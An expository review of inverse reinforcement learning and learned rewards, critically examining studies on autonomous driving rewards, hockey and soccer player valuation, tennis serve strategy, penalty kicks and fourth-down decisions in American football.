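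These results are a strong reason not to trust a reward just because an expert wrote it. In eight cases, researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and in all eight they had adjusted it by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Learning the weights from demonstrations at least replaces that trial and error with a stated procedure that others can repeat.

Learned weights are not necessarily safer than hand-written ones. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they call blind trust in such results particularly unacceptable in driving. Missing features are also harder to detect in a learned reward. If a hand-written reward has no feature for passenger comfort, comfort doesn't affect the score, and an engineer can spot the omission by reading the list of features.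 In a learned reward, the omission also changes the weights of other features, where its effect is much harder to see.

The checks can be run on learned rewards too. Suppose ordinary driving earns a net 0.5 points every five seconds under a reward like the one from Highway 101. After 100 seconds the car has earned 10 points, enough to cancel out the worst possible collision. A longer drive that ends in a crash then scores higher than staying parked. The researchers fitted the reward to choices between five-second manoeuvres and never meant it to judge whole trips, but a better human-likeness score would not reveal this kind of mistake.

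### Ranking a short list and searching for the highest score

Huang and colleagues say that their reward is tailored to scoring candidate manoeuvres and needs further study before anyone uses it for ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference matters because a faulty reward does more harm when an algorithm can search more freely for high scores.

Their own features provide an example. When a car accelerates smoothly over five seconds on an empty road, the speed, acceleration and jerk features all increase in proportion to the speed gained. So if gaining 1 metre per second is worth the discomfort, gaining 50 is too, and no feature represents the speed limit. For a driver who cares enough about speed, the reward keeps rising with speed without limit. This would hardly show in the morning rush, because getting close to the car in front lowers the score.

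With the short list of candidates, the car can gain at most 5 metres per second in one five-second plan. An algorithm that searched freely would take the car straight to the highest speed the engine allowed. The short list doesn't remove the fault, however, because the car can gain another 5 metres per second each time it replans, so something else has to cap the speed. The courtesy study penalises the squared difference from the speed limit, and Rosbach and colleagues use a target speed that changes with the situation.

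Searching for a maximum also tends to pick out errors. If equally good trajectories are scored with random errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the highest of 30 scores will be about 2 points too high on average, the highest of 4,000 about 3.6, and the highest of a million about 4.9. A longer list therefore does only moderate harm if the errors are equally large everywhere. But a reward fitted to ordinary driving is likely to be much less accurate for manoeuvres unlike any in the record, such as driving along the verge, and a free search can reach them. Knox and colleagues use Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to describe the general problem. In their account, rewards that only correlate with good driving can make driving worse when an algorithm optimises them hard.

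When a planner ranks a short list of trajectories, a faulty score can do no worse than select the worst one. If every candidate is smooth, physically possible and close to what people do, that may be a clumsy lane change. Safety therefore depends on how the list is generated, and a list can omit a manoeuvre the car needs. In the Highway 101 study, the slowest candidate is only 5 metres per second below the current speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would still be doing 15 after five seconds, so no set of weights could make it stop for an obstacle. Rosbach and colleagues include emergency stops among their candidates for this or a similar reason, and their planner must satisfy separate constraints regardless of the reward. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) likewise relies on an explicit model of the vehicle and its surroundings to bring in traffic rules and safety.

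In designs like these, an engineer can first remove every trajectory that breaks the law, leaves too small a gap or risks a collision, and then rank the rest by the learned reward. Likeness to human driving is a sensible way to choose among the remaining trajectories because other drivers are more likely to anticipate a human-like manoeuvre.

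## Match records: ranking players with a reward learned from the league

Goals are rare in ice hockey records, much as crashes are in traffic records. In the 2018–19 National Hockey League (NHL) season, a typical game produced about 3,800 recorded events, such as passes, shots and blocks, but only about six goals. Clubs want to know what the other actions were worth, because they draft, pay and trade the players who made them. Counting goals is especially unhelpful for judging defenders, whose job is mostly to prevent them.

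### The chance of the next goal

Researchers can value actions without IRL by keeping goals as the only reward and estimating how much each action changes the chance of a goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation* (Liu and Schulte, 2018) does this with 3.4 million events from the 2015–16 NHL season. After every event, a neural network estimates three probabilities: that the home team scores the next goal, that the away team does, and that nobody scores again before the game ends. It uses the puck's position and velocity, the time left, the score, any player advantage from penalties, and up to ten steps of the current spell of possession.

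Training adjusts each estimate to agree with the estimate for the next event, or with the goal itself when one is scored. This spreads value backwards from goals to the passes that led to them. The estimates describe what tends to happen given how professionals actually play, which may differ from what would happen if they played perfectly.

The *impact* of an action is the change in the team's chance of scoring next:

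$$\text{impact}_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

If a pass raises the chance that the passer's team scores the next goal from 40% to 45%, he is credited with an impact of 0.05. Blocking a shot also counts, since it lowers the chance that the other side scores next. A player's score is the sum of his impacts over the season. Liu and Schulte chose the next goal over the final result because a player whose team leads by two goals with a minute left can hardly affect who wins, though his coach still expects him to play well.

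The ranking put Taylor Hall first, with 65 points (goals plus assists), and Patrick Kane twelfth, with 106. Liu and Schulte point out that Hall made an exceptional number of passes. They also acknowledge that players get credit only for recorded individual actions, so a player who draws a defender away from the puck gets none for doing so. The teammate who acts next gets the credit instead, because his impact includes everything that has changed since the previous recorded event.

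### Learning a denser reward for two teams

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports* (Luo, Schulte and Poupart, 2020) argues that goals are too rare to serve as the only reward. Values based on goals alone differ little between situations and give most of the credit to actions close to a goal. *Valuing Sports Actions and Players with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and Schulte) calls this the score sparsity problem. In the 2018–19 season, the top 50 players by the next-goal score included only one defenceman, and the top 50 by Scoring Impact, an earlier goal-based measure, included none.

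Luo and colleagues treated 4.5 million events from 1,202 professional hockey games as expert demonstrations and used maximum-entropy IRL to infer which situations teams try to reach. A state consists of the goal difference, the period, whether a team has more or fewer players on the ice, which team is acting, and which of six regions of the rink the play is in. There are 27 types of action. The reward is a weighted sum of the state features.

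Ordinary IRL assumes a single decision-maker, but hockey has two opposing teams. Luo and colleagues handle them in turn:

1. Estimate from the records how often the away team takes each action in each state.
2. Treat the away team as part of the environment and learn a reward for the home team.
3. Swap the teams and repeat.

Luo and colleagues prove that, while the away team's policy stays fixed, every home policy has the same value in this simplified problem as in the real game. The method assumes that each team plays nearly as well as it can against how its opponents actually play. They consider this more realistic than assuming perfect opponents, because teams can see only each other's behaviour, and successful teams exploit weaknesses in it. The two rewards are for a generic home team and a generic away team, combined from all 31 clubs.

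Fitted to behaviour alone, the reward failed to reflect the importance of goals. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced a second reward $r_K$, which is 1 for scoring a goal and 0 for anything else. They first trained the weights to reproduce $r_K$, then adjusted them to maximise

$$\log(\text{probability of the recorded play}) + e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|r_\theta - r_K\|^2}$$

where $r_\theta$ is the learned reward. The second term is 1 when the two rewards coincide and shrinks quickly towards 0 as they move apart. Since it can never add more than 1, goals may influence the result mainly through the starting weights.

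The impact of an action is then its long-run value minus the value of the average action in the same state, and a player's score is again the sum of these impacts over the season. Luo and colleagues do not divide the score by ice time. They argue that better players get more ice time, so dividing would shrink the differences between players.

### How well the league-wide reward did

Luo and colleagues first measured how well each reward explained the recorded play, using the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns the play a higher probability. It was 185.0 for the goals-only reward, 53.9 for the reward learned from behaviour alone and 49.5 for the version with knowledge of goals. This shows that teams do not behave as if only goals mattered. However, the comparison favours the learned rewards, because the researchers fitted them to play from the same season and describe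 no test on held-out games.

They also report that the learned values vary much more than the goal-based ones, with a standard deviation of 1.22 against 0.096. But the units differ, since the goal-based values are probabilities averaging 0.42 and the learned values are discounted totals averaging 5.19. Each standard deviation is a little under a quarter of its average, so the larger spread doesn't show that the learned values carry more information.

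No accepted true ranking of players exists, so the main test was agreement with official statistics. The table shows correlations with the players' scores over the whole season.

| Statistic | Forwards | Defencemen and goalies |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 0.887 | 0.959 |
| Shots | 0.907 | 0.920 |
| Points | 0.908 | 0.865 |
| Goals | 0.824 | 0.701 |
| Points per game | 0.769 | 0.574 |

The learned score correlated more strongly than any competing score with 10 of the 14 official statistics. The next-goal score's correlation with points was 0.818 for forwards and 0.730 for defenders. Leaving out the knowledge of goals lowered the learned score's correlations only slightly, to 0.891 for forwards and 0.841 for defenders.

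Thirty-two of the top 50 players were defencemen, which Luo and colleagues present as a sign that the method has no obvious bias towards forwards. It may instead be biased towards defencemen, because they play more minutes and a total that grows with ice time favours them. A team normally uses 12 forwards and 6 defencemen in a game, with three forwards and two defencemen on the ice at a time, so an average forward plays about 15 minutes and an average defenceman about 20.

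### Rewards for whole teams in German soccer

In *Inferring the Strategy of Offensive and Defensive Play in Soccer*, Rahimian and Toka (2022) used match logs from the German Bundesliga to estimate rewards for teams instead of a whole league. They wanted to describe how teams decide whether to play offensively or defensively.

The method is a form of gradient-based IRL. It first fits a policy to the record, then calculates how a small change in that policy would alter the total of each feature. If the team plays nearly as well as it can by its own standards, no small change should raise its total reward. The method therefore looks for feature weights under which the effects of every small change roughly cancel out. It needs only the existing record, which suits soccer because nobody can replay a match with different tactics.

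The highest-ranked teams had their largest weights on features known before the match, and the lowest-ranked teams had larger weights on features that arise during it. Rahimian and Toka conclude that the best teams plan strategically while the worst plan for the short term. The league table is independent of the model, so this is better evidence about quality than a good fit to behaviour would be. But weak teams also fall behind more often, and a losing team has to change its plan. Comparing strong and weak teams in matches where both were behind would help separate habitual poor planning from the effects of losing.

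A table-tennis study, *Inverse reinforcement learning for strategy extraction* (2013), likewise found that learned rewards could distinguish an expert from players of other skill levels and styles. This doesn't show that a weaker player would improve by adopting the expert's reward weights, since a shot that suits an expert may be too difficult for a weaker player.

### Why a high score may not mean a good player

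In theory, Luo and colleagues' score has the advantage of being the same whichever of the equivalent rewards the algorithm finds, because subtracting the average cancels out any reward shaping.

What remains after the subtraction, however, may say little about quality. If play follows the maximum-entropy formula exactly, the difference between two long-run values is the difference between two log-probabilities, so

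$$\text{impact}(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) - \sum_b \pi(b|s)\log \pi(b|s)$$

The right-hand side depends only on how often players take each action. Suppose that in some situation players pass 60% of the time, carry the puck 30% of the time and shoot 10% of the time. A pass then earns 0.39 points, a carry loses 0.31 and a shot loses 1.40. A player who has found that shooting works well in that situation still loses points with every shot, and a player who always passes gets the top score.

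In the ideal case, a player who copied the league's habits exactly would average zero however many games he played, but the published scores rise almost in step with games played. This is possibly because the fitted model predicts more varied play than the league shows, so ordinary actions score above the model's average and get a little credit each time. The scores would then still reward typical play. A club looking for an unusual player could instead fit a reward to one star and search for others who resemble him, as *Scouting by Reward* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) does in esports.

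The score also leaves out much of how well a player carries out an action. An action's value is based on what follows it on average across the league, so two actions of the same recorded type in the same state earn the same credit, even if one is a crisp pass and the other is a pass that a teammate barely reaches. Liu and Schulte's network at least accounts for whether the action succeeded and how the puck was moving.

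Other people's decisions affect a player's score too. A coach may order a defenceman to stay back or send a forward out whenever the other team has a player in the penalty box. Weak teammates may leave a player with no good pass to make. The method treats these actions as the player's own. Luo and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward for each team or player in future work. This would describe the differences better, but it would still not show whether a player chose to stay back or followed orders.

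### How much the agreement with goals and pay proves

Someone who plays every game has more chances to pass, shoot and score than someone who plays ten, so a season total of almost anything players do will correlate with their season total of points. This makes the score's agreement with official statistics weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

The published correlations allow a rough check on how much this matters. Among defenders, the learned score correlates at 0.959 with games played and at 0.865 with points. Mathematically, games played and points must then correlate with each other at 0.69 or more:

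$$0.959 \times 0.865 - \sqrt{(1-0.959^2)(1-0.865^2)} \approx 0.69$$

So a count of a defender's games would track points almost as well as the next-goal score does (0.730), and better than four of the other measures in the comparison. The learned score tracks points more closely, but its correlation with points *per game* is only 0.574. Penalty minutes also suggest that the scores partly reflect playing time. They correlate positively with both Liu and Schulte's score (0.405) and the learned score for defenders (0.570), although penalties hurt the team. Liu and Schulte suggest that better players receive more penalties because they play more often and more aggressively.

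Liu and Schulte's score also correlated with the size of players' new contracts, at 0.666 in the following season and 0.763 in the season after that, higher than any other measure they tested. These contracts came after the games in the data, so the score predicted something outside the data. But clubs look at goals and points when they negotiate, and the score correlates with points at 0.93. The comparison did not include points alone, so it does not show whether the score predicts pay better than points do.

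They identified 32 of 258 players as underpaid in the first season and 8 of 125 in the second, and suggested that clubs need an extra season to recognise good performance. However, different players sign contracts each year, which could also explain the drop.

Their other main evidence is stability. A player's skill usually changes little within a season, so a good measure of skill should change little too. After half the season, Liu and Schulte's score already correlated with its final value at above 0.9. But the final value includes the first half of the season. If the two halves vary equally, the first half would correlate with the total at 0.71 even if the halves were uncorrelated, and a correlation of 0.9 with the total implies a correlation of about 0.62 between the halves. Luo and colleagues found their score to be the most stable of the four machine-learning measures they compared,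 and the best early predictor of season totals for goals, assists and points.

This rules out the scores being mostly noise. But a player's ice time, teammates and coach also tend to stay the same through a season, which would keep a score stable even if it didn't measure skill. A more informative test would calculate scores per minute for players who change clubs and check whether their scores stay similar at the new club. A direct test of quality would check whether teams win more with highly ranked players. Winning is easier to use as a standard for a single decision, such as where to place a tennis serve, than for a player's whole season.

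### Opponents who change their behaviour

Luo and colleagues' proof holds only while the other team's policy stays fixed. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) show how badly a reward learned under that condition can mislead someone who wants to change tactics. They study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds according to the exponential formula. They call the follower's reward *strategically identifiable* if the data determine it well enough for the leader to choose a nearly optimal policy.

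The follower's choice depends only on its average reward against the leader's mix of actions. For example, suppose a hockey team attacks down the left half the time and down the right half the time. The defence knows this mix but must choose between pressing forward and holding back before it sees which side the attack takes. Two different rewards could explain its behaviour:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
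|---|---|---|
| Extra value of pressing against a left-sided attack | 2 | −1 |
| Extra value of pressing against a right-sided attack | −1 | 2 |
| Chance of pressing against the even mix | 62% | 62% |
| Chance of pressing if every attack comes down the left | 88% | 27% |

Against the even mix, the average extra value of pressing is 0.5 under both rewards, so the defence presses equally often under either, and no number of games against this mix can show which reward is right. If the attackers want the defence to hold back, they should attack down the right under reward A and down the left under reward B.

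Bergerault and colleagues prove that, in some games, no algorithm that learns only from the follower's responses to a single leader policy can guarantee the leader a small loss, even with unlimited observations and however that policy is chosen. They propose that the leader keep changing its policy, choosing each new one to reveal as much as possible about the follower. After an initial exploratory phase, the leader's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of further observations, so halving the loss takes four times as many observations. In simulations of rangers and poachers, this approach roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried.

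This problem matters less for ranking players on a past season, when the opponents' behaviour is already fixed, than for choosing new tactics or predicting how a new signing would change a team. Sport also offers some of the variation the proof requires, because each club meets many opponents who attack in different ways. Luo and colleagues average out much of that variation by merging all clubs into one home team and one away team. A researcher could instead compare how the same defence responds to different attacks, as with the driver on two roads, provided that the defence wants the same things in every game. The result of Bergerault and colleagues also covers only single-move games between two players. Hockey unfolds over time, and they describe such games as an open problem.

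### Valuing all 22 soccer players with a reward set by hand

The most recent soccer models try to value players who are nowhere near the ball. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, used tracking data on every player in 95 matches of Japan's J1 League. Like Liu and Schulte, they specify the reward and estimate long-run values from what players actually did. The reward has three parts:

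- the value of a shot, based on where the ball is, with a weight of 1;
- an adjustment when a possession ends without a shot outside the attacking third of the pitch, with a weight of −0.5;
- having the ball in the attacking third, with a weight of 0.2.

Earlier models of this type estimated each player's values independently. When Ide and colleagues ran such a model on the same description of the game, it rated running forward as the best option for players without the ball in 99.21% of situations. In their own model, which draws on many-player game theory, the most common best direction accounted for only 17.63%. This is an improvement, because it is hard to believe that running forward is nearly always right. But as they acknowledge, variety doesn't prove that the recommended runs are good, and the two models differ in several other ways that could explain the change.

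They also compared each team's average value with its expected goals, a measure of the quality of its scoring chances, over the 2024 season. The correlation was 0.29 for the new model and −0.37 for the older one. With 20 teams, a correlation must reach about 0.45 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so both figures are weak evidence.

Because the weights are public, anyone can check what they imply. The team earns 0.2 for every time step in which the ball is in the attacking third. The data contain ten steps per second, so half a second there earns 1 point, as much as a shot that is certain to score. The values may therefore mostly measure how long a team is likely to keep the ball near the opponents' goal. A coach who disagrees with the weights can change them and see how the ranking of actions changes, although the model doesn't then re-estimate how the players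 would behave. A similar problem would be much harder to spot in a reward learned from the league.

*Construction of Football Agents by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara, 2025) uses IRL for a different purpose, to make simulated players behave more like humans. Simulated players trained with large fixed rewards for actions such as scoring had learned only to pass and shoot, without moving towards the goal. Wakabayashi et al. instead learned weights for players' relative positions from real soccer. Because the aim is humanlike play, the reward should measure resemblance to typical play.

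Simulated soccer could also provide the test that real leagues lack, because a researcher can replace one player with another, replay the same fixture a thousand times and count the wins. *Analyzing and Ranking Player Behaviours in RoboCup Soccer Simulation 2D*, a 2025 thesis, learns a maximum-entropy reward for each player in a soccer competition between computer programs.

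## Sports decisions whose goal is known: tennis serves, fourth downs and penalties

A tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, so researchers don't have to infer the goal from where the serves go. They can set the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust explain that fixing the reward this way helps researchers use the serves to identify what the player believes about the odds. The tailgater's driving put a limit only on the product of how likely he thought a crash was and how bad he thought it would be. If researchers had known how bad he thought a crash would be, they could have used his driving to put a limit on how likely he thought it was.

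When the goal is known, researchers can also check whether a decision was good by comparing how often it leads to a win with how often the alternatives would have.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty kicker and a goalkeeper each choose a side at almost the same moment, so both have to be unpredictable. Suppose a kicker scores with these probabilities. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Keeper dives to the strong side | Keeper dives to the weak side |
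|---|---|---|
| Kick to the strong side | 70% | 90% |
| Kick to the weak side | 90% | 60% |

If the kicker always chose his strong side, the keeper would always dive there and the kicker would score 70% of the time. If each of them picks that side at random 60% of the time, the kicker scores 78% of the time whichever side he aims for. Neither can then gain by changing his own behaviour, which is called a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a kicker's shots should go in equally often on both sides, and researchers can test this prediction without knowing any of the numbers in the table.

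*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes the support for this prediction in soccer as strong, citing a 2002 study by Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose and Palacios-Huerta's 2003 study, *Professionals Play Minimax*. But penalties are rare, and small mistakes are hard to detect in small samples. With 100 kicks to each side and a scoring rate of 78%, the scoring rates for the two sides would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

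Even if kickers play perfectly, a reward learned from their kicks can mislead. A maximum-entropy model would assign the strong side a reward $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, higher than the weak side, although the kicker does equally well with either. Against a new keeper who always dives to the strong side, a planner that maximises this reward would keep aiming there and score 70% of the time, instead of the 90% it would score by aiming at the weak side.

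### Are the best servers making mistakes?

A tennis server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. In equilibrium, the server should win the point equally often with each. Walker and Wooders found in 2001 that top players' win rates on serves to the left and right fitted this prediction. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, tested it on nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fitted the theory very closely and women's somewhat less so. Higher-ranked players came closer to it than lower-ranked ones.

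Anderson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a more detailed test. They used a public database in which volunteers record professional matches point by point, and focused on ten pairings of six former world number ones on hard courts. They tested whether each serve direction wins equally often in every situation, not just overall. A situation includes the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and where the server's recent first serves went. Recent directions might matter because repeating a serve makes it more accurate, or because the receiver comes to expect it.

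Tests that accounted for the directions of recent serves rejected equal chances of winning the point across serve directions for nine of the ten pairings, all except Federer serving to Djokovic, compared with only two when the tests ignored recent directions. Earlier studies may therefore have missed differences that cancel out when researchers pool the serves.

To measure how much the mistakes lowered the server's chance of winning, Anderson and colleagues worked backwards from the end of a game to find the best serve direction at every stage, assuming the receiver keeps playing as before. The table shows the estimated share of service games won in five of the pairings.

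| Server and receiver | Actual play | Best play, looking ahead to the end of the point | Best play, looking ahead to the end of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 84.8% | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8% | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 71.7% | 86.0% | 86.9% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 86.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |

Across all ten pairings, best play would raise the average from 80% to 90%. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%. Anderson and colleagues also studied 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface, including women and lower-ranked players. The average gain in these combinations was 26% of the server's existing win rate, and weaker servers had more to gain.

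### What servers seem to believe

With the reward fixed, the exponential formula connects choices to beliefs. If $W(a)$ is the chance of winning that the server believes direction $a$ offers, then

$$W(a) - W(b) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of randomness in the server's choices. Choices alone cannot determine $\lambda$, so Anderson and colleagues look for beliefs that also fit the results of the serves as well as possible.

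In the database, 66% of Nadal's first serves to Federer went to Federer's left and 13% to his right. In the version of the model where servers think only about the current point, $\lambda$, the estimated randomness in serve choices, is 0.0027 for this pairing. The formula implies that Nadal believed a serve to the left was only about 0.4 percentage points more likely to win the point than one to the right. With so little randomness, a server in the model mixes directions only if he thinks them almost equally good.

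Anderson and colleagues conclude that the losses come mainly from wrong beliefs about which serves work, and much less from poor planning. The table supports this. A server with accurate estimates who never looked beyond the current point would lose at most one percentage point compared with one who planned the whole game. When the researchers assumed that servers plan the whole game, they had to attribute implausibly pessimistic beliefs to most of them. Nadal, for example, would have had to expect to win 64% of his service games against Federer, when he won 79%.

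The inferred beliefs depend on the assumption that servers choose well given what they believe. A server who knew which serve was best but varied his serves out of habit could produce a similar record.

### Why the losses may be smaller

If Nadal had the same chance of winning every point on his serve, his improvement against Djokovic would mean winning 71% of those points instead of 59%. It is hard to believe that one of the best players in history could gain that much just by choosing serve directions differently.

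Part of the gain is probably luck, because the estimates for this pairing come from 1,405 serves and, as with driving manoeuvres, a search for the highest score tends to favour options whose estimates are too high. Anderson and colleagues tested for this by adding random errors to the estimated win rates 500 times, and their strategy still did better than actual play. But the errors were centred on the same estimates used to choose the strategy, so the test cannot remove the effect of luck in those estimates. A better check would choose the strategy using half the matches and score it on the other half.

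The directions of recent serves clearly affect where players serve next, but for eight of the ten pairings the researchers could not show that those directions affect whether the serve works.

Another difficulty is that the database records where the ball went, which may not be where the player aimed. If some serves to the body were meant to go wide, the model treats bad execution as a bad choice. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment with college players that is relevant to the distinction between choice and execution.

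Receivers would also adapt to a server who became predictable, so Anderson and colleagues do not advise players to adopt the calculated strategies. They calculated less predictable strategies too, which gained less but still did better than actual play. They consider a field experiment the ultimate test. For now, the evidence that some servers choose imperfectly is stronger than the evidence that they lose as much as the table shows.

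### Fourth downs in American football

An American football team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, the coach usually chooses between trying for the remaining yards and kicking. Close to the opponent's end zone, the team can kick for a field goal worth three points. Further away, it can punt, which gives up the ball but leaves the opponent further from scoring. If the team "goes for it" and fails, the opponent gets the ball where the play ended.

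The economist David Romer concluded in 2006 that professional football teams kick too often on fourth down. Teams seldom went for it, so he added evidence from third downs to estimate what would have happened if they had. In 2019, Yam and Lopez estimated that excessive caution loses each team about 0.4 wins per year.

Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asked what attitude to risk would make the coaches' choices optimal. They fixed the reward as points scored minus points conceded, and assumed that coaches judge each option by a *quantile* of its possible outcomes instead of the average. A coach at the 30% quantile judges an option by the outcome 30% of the way up from worst to best.

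Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going for it succeeds 60% of the time. Success gains 3 points over the rest of the game, failure loses 1.5, and a punt is worth 0. Going for it is then worth $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ points on average, so a coach who maximises the average goes for it. For a coach who judges each option by its 30% quantile, going for it counts as a loss of 1.5 points, because the worst 40% of outcomes are failures, so that coach punts. Sandholtz and colleagues look for the quantile whose recommendations differ least often from coaches' actual decisions.

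In the 2014 to 2022 seasons, coaches' choices generally matched low quantiles. Coaches were nearly always more cautious than a statistical model that maximises the chance of winning, especially in their own half. In the opponent's half, they matched the model once their chance of winning fell below 5%. After an adjustment for team strength, less cautious coaches gained slightly more points on fourth downs, but caution accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

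Even when the goal is known, the best choice on fourth down is uncertain because the odds are uncertain. The official record lists "fourth down and one yard" whether the team needs two inches or 71, and coaches go for it more often when the actual distance is shorter. Teams that are more likely to succeed also go for it more often. Both effects make going for it look safer than it would be for an average team in an average situation. Sandholtz and colleagues cite research on these biases but still conclude that coaches are too cautious in most situations.

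### Caution, error or fear of blame

A low quantile doesn't necessarily mean that a coach likes caution. In the example, a coach who maximises the average will also punt if he believes that fewer than one attempt in three succeeds. A coach who knows the odds will punt too if he expects the owner and fans to blame him for a failed attempt but forgive a punt. Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge that a coach's real objective may combine the chance of winning with social conformity, past experience and other factors.

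Some evidence suggests that coaches make mistakes on fourth down. Sandholtz and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Roach and Owens, which found that coaches react more to failed fourth-down attempts earlier in a game than to successful ones, and make worse decisions as a result. A fixed preference for caution would not produce that reaction.

Coaches also became less cautious over the nine seasons, whatever their team's chances of winning and in both halves of the field. A stable preference would not easily explain this change. Coaches may have learned the odds from statistical models that recommended going for it more often. Fear of blame could also explain the change, because a coach who can point to a model has a better defence when an attempt fails. Teams may also have replaced cautious coaches with bolder ones. Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same coaches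 over time and comparing those whose jobs are secure to those close to being sacked. If fear of blame is the main cause, secure coaches should go for it more.

The contrast with penalties may arise partly because kickers can learn from their decisions more easily than coaches can. A kicker sees at once whether the ball went in. A punt affects the rest of the game, and the coach never finds out what would have happened if he had gone for it.

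### What IRL would make of the punts

Suppose a researcher did not know the aim of football and used IRL to learn a reward from coaches' decisions. If the reward included a feature for punting, the coach in the example would seem to value a punt at more than 1.2 points for its own sake, since otherwise he would go for it.

This reward could pass the usual tests, because it would predict next week's punts well and a simulated coach who maximised it would behave like a real one. The researcher could discover the problem only by comparing the decisions with points or wins, whose value nobody had to infer from the coaches' behaviour. The hockey reward learned from a whole league could have the same problem, because it credits players for doing what is typical.

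Estimating a risk attitude instead of a bonus for punting has the same problem. The excess kicking is then treated as a preference for caution, and a planner optimized for that preference would keep kicking.

### When winning is not the whole goal

Setting the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss is an assumption too. Anderson and colleagues' reward stops at the end of the service game, but a player may save energy for the next set, protect a sore shoulder, hold back a favourite serve for a more important point, or enjoy winning in a particular style. Coaches also want to keep their jobs, and clubs want to sell tickets and develop young players. In leagues that give the worst teams first choice of new players, a club may even gain from losing games late in a bad season.

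The size of the loss helps us judge whether such goals could explain it. A coach might well accept 0.4 fewer wins in a season of 16 or 17 games to lower his risk of being fired. It is much harder to think of a goal for which Nadal would give up one in five of his service games against Djokovic, so either he badly misjudged his own serves or the estimated loss is too high.

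## Rating studies: do human judges agree with learned scores?

Researchers can check a tennis serve or a fourth-down decision against points and wins. Lane changes offer no similar check, because nearly all of them end safely, whether the driver made them well or badly, but researchers can ask people to judge the driving. These ratings are useful because they don't come from the behaviour being judged. A planner that copies a driver who follows too closely gets an excellent score for human likeness, but a judge can rate both poorly.

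### How people drive and how they want to be driven

A manufacturer could fit a reward to each owner's driving so that the car drives the way its owner does. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people would want such a car.

Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session they sat as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the route in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs, and changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out wobbles in the steering so that they wouldn't recognise it. The participants then rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers measured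 how defensive each style was using features such as the gap to the car in front and the speed at junctions.

On average, participants preferred a style more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). Yet on each of the four driving tasks, 80% to 93% preferred the style they *thought* was closest to their own. Between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style, compared with 75% expected from random guessing among four options.

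A reward fitted to these participants' recorded driving could predict how they drove perfectly, and they could still prefer a more cautious car to one that used that reward.

The study is small, and its p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats about 60 preferences from 15 people as independent. The effect was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. On another, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the participants' own, because several of them had driven more cautiously than the defensive car. One participant complained that a car driving in their own style left more room than they would have. People may also be more inclined to say a driving style is their own if they enjoyed the ride, which may partly explain the link between the style they preferred and the one they thought was theirs.

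*MAVERIC* (2023) summarises other studies with similar results. Ekman and others found that passengers trusted a defensive style more, in an experiment where a hidden human stood in for the automated system. Yusof and others found that people preferred defensive driving, and that aggressive drivers preferred it even more strongly. Together, the studies support the direction of the difference fairly well, but not its size.

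### One expert's choices between pairs of paths

Researchers can train a model directly on people's judgements instead of inferring a standard from behaviour. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Given camera images and a map, the model picks the better of two four-second paths. This is not IRL, because the model learns from someone's verdicts on driving rather than from driving alone.

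The researchers wanted to improve on EPDMS, a widely used hand-written score. EPDMS multiplies penalties for serious faults, such as collisions and running red lights, by a weighted average of other measures, such as progress and lane keeping. A car fails on lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. A driver who moves over to pass a stopped lorry can therefore lose lane-keeping points, while one who stays stuck behind it keeps them. Recorded human drivers failed on lane keeping in 13% of the benchmark's test scenes.

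Each pair in the study consisted of the path a human had driven and an alternative from a library of paths. The researchers chose pairs in which one path was better on lane keeping and the other on progress, or in which the two differed only in progress. The study's main author judged all 1,166 test pairs alone, discarding any that seemed too ambiguous.

EPDMS matched this expert's judgment on 41.4% of the pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 matched it on 55.2% without any special training, and DriveCritic on 76.0%. The low figure for EPDMS doesn't show how it performs on ordinary driving, because the researchers had looked for scenes in which it tends to misjudge human drivers.

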